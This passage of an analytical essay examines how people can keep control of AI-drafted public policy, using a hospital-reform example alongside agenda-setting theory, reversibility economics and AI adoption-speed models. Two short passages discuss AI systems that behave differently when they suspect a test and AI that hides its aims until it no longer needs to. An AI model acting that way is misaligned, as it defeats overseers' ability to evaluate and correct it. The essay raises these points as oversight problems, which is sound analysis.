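A reviewer may find a mistake too late to correct it easily. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that chooses a software component and then builds and tests everything else around it. By the time a developer looks at the result, replacing the component means redoing most of the work. Stopping the agent earlier would have avoided this, but a developer who stops it too early won't have enough information to judge the choice.

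Speed here means how much work gets done per unit of time, and pace means how that work is spread over time. Under "deliberate pacing", an agent might work at full speed for a day and then wait for a person before its next important decision. In the hospital case, a good time to pause would be after the ambulance routes are ready but before anyone closes a ward. The annual rate cap doesn't create that pause, because agents could move all 900 beds in the first week of March and leave the board nothing to review until November.

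This proposal has little evidence behind it so far. Reichel and colleagues reviewed 20 sources on why software developers slow down, 12 of them from outside academic publishing, and have yet to run their planned studies of when a pause helps. Most of the sources assume that developers write code themselves and think about it as they write. When an agent writes the code, that thinking no longer happens unless someone sets aside time for it. The same applies to other work. An official who has spent months drafting a hospital plan by hand knows the hospitals better than one who has read a finished draft.

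The law offers limited help in leaving the choice of plan to people. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the human-oversight rules in the European Union's AI Act suit systems that act through a human user, but fit poorly with agents meant to work largely alone. Most of the Act's duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, and the EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

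### Judging a plan by a trial

The board could try a plan in two districts before adopting it nationally. This works less well if the AI system behaves differently during a trial. Some models say they suspect they are being tested, a problem that the UK AI Security Institute raised in December 2026. A system's good conduct when it suspects a test is weak evidence of how it acts when it doesn't, though the suspicion itself isn't misbehaviour.

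How much this matters for the hospitals depends on what the board wants to learn from the trial. The trial is still informative about whether stroke patients do better in regional centres, because patients will recover or die whatever the planner suspects. It is much less informative about whether the agent that assigns ambulances can manage a national budget unsupervised, because both trial districts are closely watched. Unannounced audits during ordinary operation would be better evidence, because a real emergency call looks the same to the agent whether or not an auditor will read the log.

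### Who writes the options

A board that understands every draft and has plenty of time may still have little control if one party writes all the drafts. Political scientists call the party that decides which plans go to a vote the agenda setter.

The simplest case is a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, imagine an official who wants the largest budget that voters will approve. Suppose the deciding member of the hospital board thinks the right budget is 100 and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If refusal leaves the budget at 90, she will accept up to 110. If refusal leaves it at 40, she will accept up to 160, and if refusal leaves the hospitals with nothing, she will accept up to 200. Romer and Rosenthal prove that, as long as the fallback budget is below what the middle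 voter wants, a lower fallback never reduces the budget the official can get approved and usually increases it.

The power to refuse is therefore only as useful as the fallback. This is a problem for a scheme built on short, expiring permissions. In 1978 the US Congress was considering laws that would end federal programmes every few years unless it renewed them. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could strengthen the agencies, because an overworked committee would not dare let an important programme lapse and might approve whatever the agency asked for. An AI agent whose authority ends every Sunday could put the board in the same position. Once ambulances can't run without the agent, whoever drafts the renewal can ask for a great deal. Keeping the twelve old wards equipped costs money, but it allows the board to say no. A rule that last year's arrangements continue whenever the board rejects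 every draft would help in the same way.

Romer and Rosenthal's formal model covers one vote, but a planning cycle involves many, which gives the agenda setter another kind of power. The classic result is from McKelvey's *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976). If a vote involves at least two issues, the agenda setter can almost always find a series of majority votes that leads from any policy to any other, as long as people vote for the option they prefer each time. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) showed that this holds under fairly weak assumptions about what voters want, and that the series can end at a policy everyone likes less than another available one.

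### Three approved steps that leave everyone worse off

Three regions, A, B and C, each hold 10 units of hospital funding. Each year's plan takes 2 units from one region, gives 0.5 to each of the others and wastes the remaining unit. A plan may take at most 2 units from any region and must be approved by a majority of regions.

| | Region that loses 2 | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
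| Start | | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Year 1 | A | 8 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 29 |
| Year 2 | B | 8.5 | 8.5 | 11 | 28 |
| Year 3 | C | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |

Every plan passes by two votes to one, but after three years every region has gone from 10 units to 9, a change nobody would have voted for. If the pattern continued for 27 years, each region would have 1 unit left, and no plan would have broken the cap. The right to undo a step doesn't help much, because in year 1 B and C would vote against giving back what they had just gained.

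This outcome depends on majority rule, which lets two regions impose a loss on the third. It also depends on the regions comparing each plan only with the current year's holdings, and on the agenda setter offering no other plan. If the regions voted on all three years as one package, they would all reject it. Looking ahead helps less when they vote year by year. If next year's plan will come whatever B does now, B only loses half a unit by refusing this year's plan. Two regions could agree to refuse all such plans, but each would have to trust the other to turn down an attractive offer.

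*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that foresight can do little to protect voters from an agenda setter. In its model, voters foresee everything that will follow from each vote, and the agenda setter can make a new proposal after each round but can't make binding promises. Everyone knows which round is the last, and only the policy that survives it takes effect. The paper proves that, given enough rounds, the agenda setter gets their favourite policy if and only if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that they and a majority both prefer. When the agenda setter can move money between voters, this condition holds under any voting rule that gives nobody a veto, and under majority rule three rounds are enough.

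Applied to the three regions, the result looks absurd at first. Let the agenda setter keep whatever the regions lose, and drop the limit of 2 units. At each vote, the agenda setter offers one hundredth of a unit more to the two regions that are cheapest to please, and takes everything from the third:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| First proposal | 0 | 10.01 | 10.01 |
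| Second proposal | 0.01 | 10.02 | 0 |
| Third proposal | 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 |

Region A votes for the first proposal, even though it would take everything A has, because A and C would both end up with less if they refused. After a refusal, there would be two votes left, and the same tactics would leave A with 0.01 and C with nothing. If they agree, A ends with 0.02 and C with 0.01. Each region is reasoning correctly, but together they lose nearly everything. With the limit of 2 units back in place, the same tactics would still cause a loss, but a much smaller one, leaving each region with about 8 units after one year.

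This result depends on a known last vote. Ali and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an agenda setter has far less power when voters can keep reopening the question forever, and they note that an agenda setter without a natural deadline would gain from inventing one. The hospital board's February deadline can therefore add to the power of whoever sets the agenda, even if it looks neutral.

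Real voters are less far-sighted and less selfish than those in the theory, and real agenda setters don't know exactly what everyone wants. Still, there is some evidence that the effect also occurs in practice. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports research suggesting that controlling the agenda is sometimes enough to determine what a group decides, though the limits of that power were not yet known.

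### Rules that block it

Giving every region a veto would end the example in its first year, because A would refuse. The two mountain districts could also block the stroke plan, and a veto could stop almost any other reform that hurts someone. If a plan does more good than harm, the winners can avoid a veto by compensating the losers and still be better off. In the example they can't, because B and C together gain 1 unit while A loses 2.

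A gentler rule is to hold a regular vote between the current arrangement and an older one. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) explains that under normal parliamentary procedure in Britain and America, the status quo enters the voting last, so a bill must still beat it after all the amendments. In the example, a vote after year 2 to return to 10 each would pass because A and B have 8.5 each. After year 3, it would pass unanimously. A review that looks back only one year, like the hospital board's, would miss this. The rule also works only if people can still restore the older arrangement, which becomes harder as more decisions build on the new one.

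Competing drafts would remove the waste. A rival drafter could respond to the plan that takes 2 from A by proposing to take 1.4 and give 0.7 to each of the other regions. All three regions would prefer that, and no funding would be lost. The majority could still take funding from one region each year, but the total would stay at 30. This requires drafters who actually compete. Models from several companies may not, if they all learned from much the same data or if every company wants the same larger budget. Buying drafts from five suppliers is cheap, but it is much harder to find out whether the suppliers would ever disagree about something that matters to all five.

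Feld and colleagues also offer some support for a rate cap. In their model, each voter has a favourite point on a map of possible policies and prefers whatever is nearer to it. A circle around the centre of opinion, which they call the yolk, is small when opinion is close to having a clear middle. An agenda setter can easily move policy towards the centre, but moving it away takes large swings back and forth across the map, which a limit on the size of each step rules out. Suppose the yolk has a radius of 1 and no plan may move policy by more than 6. If policy starts 2 from the centre, an agenda setter can move it 2 further out in one vote. If it starts 10 away, they can add at most about 0.6, and if it starts 30 away, 0.2. Without the limit, they could add close to 2 in each case.

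So a rate cap may protect a society from being led to extremes when people disagree about where policy should be, but not when they are dividing something up and each wants a larger share, as the three regions do. Hospital reform involves both kinds of disagreement.

Someone also has to set the cap, and that decision too can be shaped by whoever draws up the options. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes that a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments set the pace of the most advanced AI. Independence would stop a company from writing the assembly's options directly. But the members would still depend on experts to identify the options, and many of those experts would be using AI.

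### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In late November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whether people should keep these choices. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI once that is safe. Supporters argue that if AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, more people will die if we refuse to let it decide. They compare this with self-driving cars, which people would have good reason to prefer once statistics showed they were safer than human drivers.

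Mills linked this view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical" cases over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide worse. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, objected to any "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Castro (2026) reported in Newsweek, in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

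Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to democratic processes and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what their companies build. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that his reply did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that support for a handover was still a reasonable reading of Amodei's writing.

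Some people in the industry expect a handover without wanting one. The Harvard Crimson reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) that Ball calls this the "silent consensus" and told a Harvard audience that people share it because they think a handover is inevitable. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone building AI at a large company who said a handover was not his preferred outcome but that he could see no other. If enough people in the industry believe this, they have less reason to build anything like the hospital board, and their belief may help bring the handover about.

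Amodei, Altman and Wang all say that people should stay in control, so the executives disagree less about principle than the headlines suggested. Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task is useful, but it doesn't settle the hospital case. Assigning an ambulance to an emergency call is clearly a task, and deciding which towns keep a stroke ward is closer to governing, but an AI system that redraws ambulance routes every night may in practice decide which towns keep one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) suggests a more practical test, under which delegation alone doesn't take power from people if they keep the right to decide, can replace the system, and have institutions able to change the arrangement. A ministry could check these three conditions every year, for instance by running the ambulance service without its AI for a day.

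The comparison with self-driving cars is strongest where everyone agrees on what a better result is. Almost everyone wants fewer road deaths, so a good enough safety record could settle whether people or software should drive. The stroke plan saved lives nationally but led to more deaths in two mountain districts. With better forecasts, the board would know more exactly how many people would die in each place, but it would still have to decide whether the trade-off was fair.

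## Reversible steps and the value of waiting

The hospital board could reopen the wards in the two mountain districts because the staff still had a right to return. But that right lasts only eighteen months from March, until September of the following year. The board holds its reviews every November, so only one takes place while the old arrangement is still available. The next comes two months after the right ends.

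Anyone who calls a step reversible should say who can undo it and how much of the old situation will come back, as well as the time and cost involved. The time has to be long enough to discover a mistake as well as repair it. David Collingridge, a British writer on the control of technology, included discovery in his definition in the early 1980s. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes him as calling a decision easy to correct when people can discover a mistake "quickly and cheaply" and the mistake imposes only small costs, which they can remove quickly and at little expense.

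The ministry pays to keep twelve empty wards ready whether or not it needs them, and it pays again if it moves the patients back. Reopening the wards also doesn't bring back anyone who died in an ambulance. Undoing a step usually stops further harm but doesn't repair the harm already done. Reversibility is therefore a matter of degree, and *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* (Davis and Cairns, 2015) studies investments across the full range from completely irreversible to completely reversible.

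### Four hard cases

Suppose an AI system discovers an easy way to forge medical records, and the ministry publishes the method so that hospitals can defend themselves. The ministry can easily take the page down within an hour, but everyone who copied the method will still have it. The ministry can then only make the method less useful by changing how hospitals store records. Telling twenty hospital security teams first would also be irreversible, but fewer people could misuse the method while the hospitals prepared.

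Closing a profession is easy to reverse at first and becomes harder every year. Suppose a country stops training radiologists because AI reads scans better. In the first year it could reopen the courses. If half of the remaining radiologists leave every eight years, only a quarter are left after sixteen, and they are the only people who can teach the next generation. If training takes ten years, a shortage that the country discovers in year sixteen will last until at least year twenty-six. A small training programme would keep the profession alive, but it would look like a waste of money every year the AI worked well.

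A habit of relying on AI can be hard to break even if switching the system off takes a minute. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to withdraw even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. Teachers may have planned their lessons around the chatbot, and pupils can use another one at home, so cancelling the school's contract would not end the habit. A trial that ended before habits formed would probably be too short to show the effect on learning.

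Dismantling an institution that could do the AI's work can make other steps harder to undo. Suppose a ministry closes its own planning offices because AI drafts better plans. Staff in those offices might have noticed a fault in the AI's drafts, and the ministry would have needed them if it wanted to stop using AI. Closing one of five offices is easy to reverse because the other four can train replacement staff, but once all five are closed, nobody is left to train them.

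Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, warns that by the time one AI design proves harmful, it may be so far ahead of its rivals that switching to a safer one is impractical. He cites research on nuclear power, where military needs steered the choice of technology away from designs that might have been safer and more efficient. He proposes public funding for designs that few people use, even while another dominates the market.

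### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists call the option value that comes from new information "quasi-option value". The OECD credits the idea to work published separately in 1974 by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and by Claude Henry. Quasi-option value arises only if the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible and there is more to learn. Arrow and Fisher had in mind decisions such as whether to develop a natural area, but the same arithmetic applies to launching an AI system.

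Suppose the system has a 0.7 probability of being good and bringing a gain of 10 in each of two periods, and a 0.3 probability of being bad and bringing a loss of 20 in each. Without further information, the expected value of using it is $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$ per period, so an irreversible launch now is worth 2.

If the ministry will learn after one period whether the system is good, whether or not anyone uses it, waiting is worth $0.7 \times 10 = 7$, because the ministry then launches only a good system. A reversible launch is worth $1 + 7 = 8$, because it brings an average gain of 1 in the first period and the ministry continues in the second only if the system is good.

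If the ministry can find out whether the system is good only by using it, waiting teaches it nothing. It faces the same gamble with one period left, which is worth 1. It would do better to start at half scale, even if that step can't be reversed, and expand only if the system is good. The first period is then worth 0.5. In the second, the ministry gains 10 from a good system at full scale or loses 10 on a bad one stuck at half scale, for an expected value of $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 10 = 4$. The total is 4.5.

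| | Time alone reveals the truth | Only use reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible launch at full scale | 2 | 2 |
| Wait one period, then decide | 7 | 1 |
| Irreversible start at half scale, expanded only if good | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Reversible launch at full scale | 8 | 8 |

If waiting is enough to reveal whether the system is good, the option value is 6, the difference between waiting with the prospect of learning (7) and waiting without it (1). Waiting is worth only 5 more than an irreversible launch, however, because it gives up the first period's average gain. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) found in *Quasi-Option Value* that a critic of Arrow and Fisher had confused these two quantities. The advantage of waiting can be negative, although option value never is. If the system were good with probability 0.9, launching at once would be worth 14 and waiting only 9, even though the launch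 is irreversible and the information would be free. Launching and waiting are worth the same when that probability is 0.8.

Fisher and Hanemann also thought that in most environmental decisions, people can learn about a resource without using it. Biologists, for example, can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without anyone clearing the forest, whereas an oil company finds out whether a field holds oil by drilling there. They added that when people must use a resource to learn about it, the right policy depends on how much use is enough. In the example, if an irreversible trial at a fraction $s$ of full scale settles the matter, it is worth $7 - 5s$. That is 4.5 for a trial in half the country and 6.9 for one in a fiftieth of it, so a small pilot that settles the question is almost as valuable as learning the answer without any irreversible step.

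The ministry can use the same figures to decide how much to pay for reversibility. If waiting is enough to reveal whether the system has a fault, reversibility raises the value of the best course from 7 to 8, so it is worth 1. If the ministry can learn this only by using the system, and half scale is the smallest informative trial, reversibility raises the value from 4.5 to 8, so it is worth 3.5. Spare wards are therefore worth more when nobody can find a fault without running the new system. These values assume that the launch can be undone. If there is an even chance that undoing it fails, the launch is worth only 5, and a ministry that could learn by waiting should wait, because waiting is worth 7.

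### A speed limit for a technology that cannot shrink

In the model of Koh and Sanguanmoo, a regulator caps how far a firm may scale up a technology that is either good ($\theta = 1$) or bad ($\theta = 0$). The technology's level in period $t$, $\ell_t$, never falls. Society's payoff each period is $v(\theta, \ell)$, which rises with the level if the technology is good and falls if it is bad. The firm's payoff is $g(v)$, where $g$ is increasing and convex and $g(0) = 0$. For example, the firm might receive all of society's gains but bear only half of its losses.

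Since the firm and the regulator learn both by doing and by waiting, the probability $\mu_{\ell,t}$ that the technology is good depends on both the level and the date. The model also allows later evidence to change the meaning of earlier evidence. For example, a slight rise in readmissions that looked like chance in the first year of a hospital plan might later prove to be the first sign of a side effect.

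To find the levels it would choose itself, using only its own information, the regulator solves

$$\max_{\ell_1 \le \dots \le \ell_T} \ \mathbb{E}\big[V_1 + \beta V_2 + \beta^2 V_3 + \dots + \beta^{T-1} V_T\big],$$

where $V_t$ is society's expected payoff in period $t$ and $\beta$ makes later payoffs count a little less. Call the solution $\bar\ell_1, \dots, \bar\ell_T$ and its value $D$. The adaptive speed limit $\phi^*$ then charges the firm

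$$\phi^*_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \ell_t \le \bar\ell_t, \\ \infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The cap $\bar\ell_t$ depends on what the regulator has learned. After bad news it stops rising, but it never falls, since the technology can't shrink.

This rule limits the level that the firm may have reached by each date, whereas the law in the hospital case caps the rate of change. A firm that starts slowly may therefore catch up in one jump. Under such a rule, a ministry that moved no beds in the first year could move 4,000 in the second, rather than the 2,000 that the hospital law would allow.

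The first theorem concerns the worst case. Let $W(\phi, F, g)$ be society's expected payoff under policy $\phi$ if the firm learns in the way $F$ and has the payoff function $g$. The theorem is that

$$\inf_{F,g} W(\phi^*, F, g) \;=\; \sup_{\phi}\, \inf_{F,g} W(\phi, F, g) \;=\; D.$$

The speed limit guarantees society as much as it would get if the regulator ran the technology itself, and no other policy guarantees more.

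The first half of the proof shows that no policy can guarantee more than $D$, because the firm might know only what the regulator knows. In that case, the regulator could have done anything the firm did, and $D$ is the best the regulator could have achieved.

The harder half is to show that society never gets less than $D$ under the speed limit. Compare stopping at some level with going on to a higher one. If stopping is worth $\Delta_F$ more to the firm and $\Delta_S$ more to society, then

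$$\Delta_S \ge \frac{\Delta_F}{g'(0)},$$

where $g'(0)$ is the slope of $g$ for small gains and is positive. So whenever the firm gains by stopping, society does too. With the numbers used earlier, a firm that bears half the losses would hold back for a single period only if the system were good with probability below one half. Society would already want to hold back below two thirds. Koh and Sanguanmoo then work backwards from the last period to show that the same comparison holds when stopping also keeps later choices open.

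Two versions of the earlier example show how the limit works. In both, the passage of time is enough to reveal whether the system is good. If the probability that it is good is 0.7, the cap is zero in the first period, so the speed limit begins as a pause. If the probability is 0.9, the regulator would launch at once, so the cap is full scale from the start and $D$ is 14. If the firm in the second version already knows whether the system is good and bears half the losses, it launches only a good system. The regulator then benefits from the firm's knowledge without having to ask for it, and society's expected gain is $0.9 \times 20 = 18$.

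The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep to its policy. A policy is time-consistent if, after any history $h$, there is no other policy $\phi'$ for the remaining periods with

$$W_h(\phi', F, g) \ge W_h(\phi, F, g)$$

for every possible firm and a strict improvement for at least one. If the technology has finitely many levels, $\phi^*$ is the only policy that is time-consistent and guarantees $D$.

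This is because any other policy that guarantees $D$ must forbid the firm to exceed the same cap and must not make reaching the cap more expensive than stopping short. It could still pay the firm a subsidy for reaching the cap, but that would give a firm with bad news a reason to continue, and the regulator would then do better to cancel the subsidy. Only the plain limit leaves the regulator with nothing to cancel. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo had considered only learning by doing and arrived at a more complicated policy, a fixed tax on risky research with a hard quota on experiments.

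The assumptions are demanding:

- There is one firm. With several, the regulator would have to divide the cap among them, and each might wait for the others to take the risk of learning.
- Levels never fall. This makes caution more valuable than it would be for the stroke plan, which the ministry can partly undo.
- Enforcement is perfect. The infinite charge means that the firm never exceeds the cap, even in secret.
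- The technology is simply good or bad at every scale. Moving some stroke care into regional centres could help while moving all of it would do harm, and the model has no room for that.

One extension drops the assumption that waiting is useful only for learning. A bad technology may become good over time, for instance if researchers develop a defence against its harms, and this may happen more slowly at larger scales. A speed limit that accounts for this is still the best policy in the same two senses. The theorems don't establish whether any limit is needed yet. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because scaling AI up since then has taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

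### How fast to adopt

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger only as time passes. In their model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. A disaster may occur, which would show that the new technology does more harm than good. Each year without a disaster makes one look less likely. If one does occur, some of the sectors using the new technology can't switch back.

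In the simplest version, society should move a sector to the new technology once

$$Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho - g_O} + \frac{(\delta - 1)\,Q_N}{\rho - g_N}\right].$$

The left side is the immediate gain, where $Q_N$ and $Q_O$ are the sector's output with the new and the old technology. On the right, $\mu\lambda$ is the current yearly risk of disaster and $\eta$ is the chance of being unable to switch back. The bracket is everything the sector would lose from then on if it were stuck. In the bracket, $g_N$ and $g_O$ are the corresponding growth rates, $\rho$ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and $\delta$ is the damage relative to the sector's output.

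Acemoglu and Lensman give an example with a 20 per cent chance of an eventual disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors could not switch back to the old technology. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is still coming falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. If the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year and the old one at 2 per cent, the best path to full adoption takes about 40 years, slowly at first and then faster. If the new technology grows at 3.8 per cent, the best path takes almost 60 years.

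A better technology should spread more slowly, because the damage grows with the technology's abilities and a short delay gives up little when most of the benefit lies far in the future. In the formula, the last term grows very large as $g_N$ approaches $\rho$, which is 4 per cent in the example. In sectors where the damage is small compared with output, a better technology should instead spread faster.

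The figures of 40 and 60 years deserve some caution because the new technology in the model starts out no better than the old one, so there is little reason to adopt it early. With these numbers, the formula delays the first adoption until about year 18 in the slower case and year 9 in the faster one. A country whose AI is already better than what it replaces would start sooner. The model also fails if growth exceeds the discount rate, because the future then has infinite value. It therefore cannot be applied to an economy that doubles every year, which the *AI 2040* scenario would allow.

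A more robust result is that when firms bear only part of the harm from a technology, they adopt it too early and may adopt the most harmful uses first. For example, AI that spreads disinformation on social media could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A uniform tax would slow all adoption without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that it can help to let low-risk sectors choose when to adopt while high-risk ones wait until a set date. This result is a problem for any rate cap that counts all change alike, as the hospital law does when it treats a stroke bed and a physiotherapy bed as the same.

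Gans starts from the opposite assumption, that people learn about harm only by using the technology, and that more use makes the harm more likely to show. In his two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the chance of finding this out in the first period equals the share of full scale that society adopts. The prospect of learning then affects the best speed as follows, where an optimist is someone who would adopt even without it:

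| | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| People learn by using it | Faster | Optimists slow down, some pessimists speed up |
| People learn in the laboratory | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists don't change |

In the numerical example, a full launch is again worth 8 if adoption is reversible. It remains worthwhile until the chance of a bad system exceeds 50 per cent, whereas someone who ignored learning would refuse to launch above one third. (The draft gives a higher threshold, but its payoff formula shows that this is a sign error.) If adoption is irreversible, starting at a share $s$ of full scale is worth $1 + 7s - 6s^2$. The best starting share is about 58 per cent, which is worth about 3. This is less than the 4.5 in the first table because a partial trial may now miss the harm.

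Someone who expects the system to do badly might also launch it, in order to learn. If the system were good with probability 0.65, using it would lose 0.5 a period on average, and nobody would launch it without a chance to learn. With that chance, the best starting size for a launch that can't be reversed is about 46 per cent of full scale. A later article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, which makes most sense if a small trial reveals more than a proportionate share of the information.

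Acemoglu and Lensman disagree with Gans mostly about how people find out about harm, and the answer differs from one harm to another. Engineers can test ambulance software on last year's emergency calls before any ambulance moves. Gans points out that laboratory tests work less well when people change their behaviour in response. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still change how people behave once everyone uses it. Some harms, such as the gradual loss of skill among doctors who rely on AI, appear only after both use and time. For those, it is probably sensible to start small and then wait a long time. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit allows this, but neither of the simpler models captures it.

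In both simpler models, the absence of bad news also counts as good news. This is reasonable for a side effect, but much less so for an AI system that hides its aims until it no longer needs to. With such a system, twenty years without bad news would leave the risk close to the initial 20 per cent, and more use would make society more dependent without revealing anything. Waiting or running a larger trial solves this only if researchers use the time to find a better test.

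### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people could easily change a technology while it is young, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow". His example was the car. In 1908 nobody could foresee the air pollution it would cause, and by the time everyone could see it, too many other things depended on cars for people to change them easily.

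*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later reply, attributes the early ignorance to the fact that a young technology is still changing and its effects appear only as people build, deploy and scale it. Discovering those effects therefore requires learning by use (the right-hand column of the first table). The dilemma is much milder for harms that researchers can discover in a laboratory while the technology is still small.

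Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless, so he advised people to prefer technologies that are easy to correct. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists his warning signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Many small units are easier to change than a few large ones, but they give up economies of scale. By these criteria, replacing twelve stroke wards with four regional centres makes the health service harder to correct, even though it saves lives overall. Buying AI for all 200 hospitals from one supplier would do the same, even if it were cheaper.

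He also described how a mistake can go unnoticed in any review. Energy planners expected demand to grow and built power stations to meet it. Consumers then used the extra electricity, so the forecast seemed right. The same could easily happen to a ministry that buys more AI than it needs. Staff would find uses for the spare capacity, and the November review would show high demand.

Croy objected that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can tell early on how much to spend on it. In 1908, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution or of failing to monitor it. If people really knew nothing about the future, they would have no more reason to choose an easily corrected technology than any other. Speed also sometimes matters more than ease of correction, as in the search for a cure for AIDS.

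The numerical example supports him. When time alone revealed the truth, reversibility was worth 1. If a bad system lost 40 a period instead of 20, the ministry would wait whether or not it could undo a launch, and reversibility would be worth nothing. So the value of reversibility depends on the size of a loss that nobody has yet seen. But Croy didn't think people were usually so ignorant. They could foresee far more about the electric car in 1990 than about the petrol car in 1908. He suggested making sure that some technologies under development are easy to correct, without requiring it of all of them, and relying more on prediction as knowledge improves.

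Genus and Stirling raise two further difficulties. Problems such as climate change may need large changes quickly, which is hard to reconcile with small, correctable steps. Collingridge also wanted the groups that a technology affects to share power over it, each with a veto, but he didn't explain how to identify those groups or how to make sure that anyone listened to them.

A veto over every plan would probably have stopped the stroke reform before it saved anyone. A right to demand reversal might share power better. The two mountain districts could accept the plan on condition that either may reopen its own ward within the eighteen months without the board's agreement. The people with the longest ambulance journeys would then decide whether their own ward reopened, and the reform could go ahead everywhere else.

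## The case for small steps in public policy

Governments reformed their health services in small steps long before anyone proposed the same approach for AI, and political scientists have argued for almost seventy years about whether it is wise. The best-known defence is "The Science of 'Muddling Through'", a 1959 article by the American political scientist Charles Lindblom. He defended what is now known as incrementalism, in which policymakers make small changes to existing policy and correct it as results come in.

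### Lindblom's two methods

Lindblom compared a "root" method, which builds each policy up from first principles, with a "branch" method, which starts from the present policy. A teaching summary, the University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, presents the comparison as five contrasts:

| Comprehensive planning (root) | Successive limited comparisons (branch) |
|---|---|
| Officials settle their aims before they study policies | Officials work out what they want while they compare policies |
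| They then look for the best means to those aims | They often can't separate means from ends |
| A good policy is the best means to an agreed aim | A good policy is one that people can agree on, even if their aims differ |
| They consider every important factor | They leave out many important outcomes, options and values |
| They rely heavily on theory | They compare one step with the next and need little theory |

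A health ministry using the root method would first decide how much extra ambulance travel time it would accept for each life saved. It would then list the possible ways of arranging 40,000 hospital beds, predict the results of each and pick the best. A ministry using the branch method would compare two or three plans for stroke care, each changing a dozen hospitals. It would ignore maternity wards, because all the plans treat them alike. The following year it would compare a few more plans.

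### Less to predict and less to agree on

Lindblom's first reason for preferring small steps was that people can't carry out the root method. Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, used the US federal budget as an example. It then came to about $70 billion and filled 2,000 pages, with thousands more pages of committee hearings. He doubted that anyone could understand it well enough to make all the comparisons a full review requires. Dividing the work among committees helps, but someone still has to fit the parts together, and each committee develops its own aims. An official who considers only policies close to the present one has to predict only the effects of the differences.

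AI has weakened this argument, since a current system can read 2,000 pages in minutes. But Lindblom was also concerned about missing information, and no document shows how patients and doctors will respond to a plan that nobody has tried. The hospital board also has to understand whatever the AI proposes, and people read no faster now than they did in 1961.

Second, people can choose a policy without first agreeing on its purpose. Lindblom compared officials with a car buyer, who learns how much speed, status and looks matter to them by comparing cars, rather than by ranking those qualities in advance. A group can also agree on a sales tax for different reasons. On the hospital board, a doctor might support regional stroke centres because they save lives, and a finance official because they need fewer night shifts.

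However, the disagreement is likely to come back at the November review. If deaths have fallen but costs have risen, the doctor will call the plan a success and the official will call it a failure. The board then can't decide whether to undo the plan until the two of them settle the disagreement they avoided in February.

The third reason is that mistakes stay small, assuming that small steps have small effects. An official who takes one small step can compare the result with the forecast before taking another, and can often repair an error quickly.

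### Interests that speak up later

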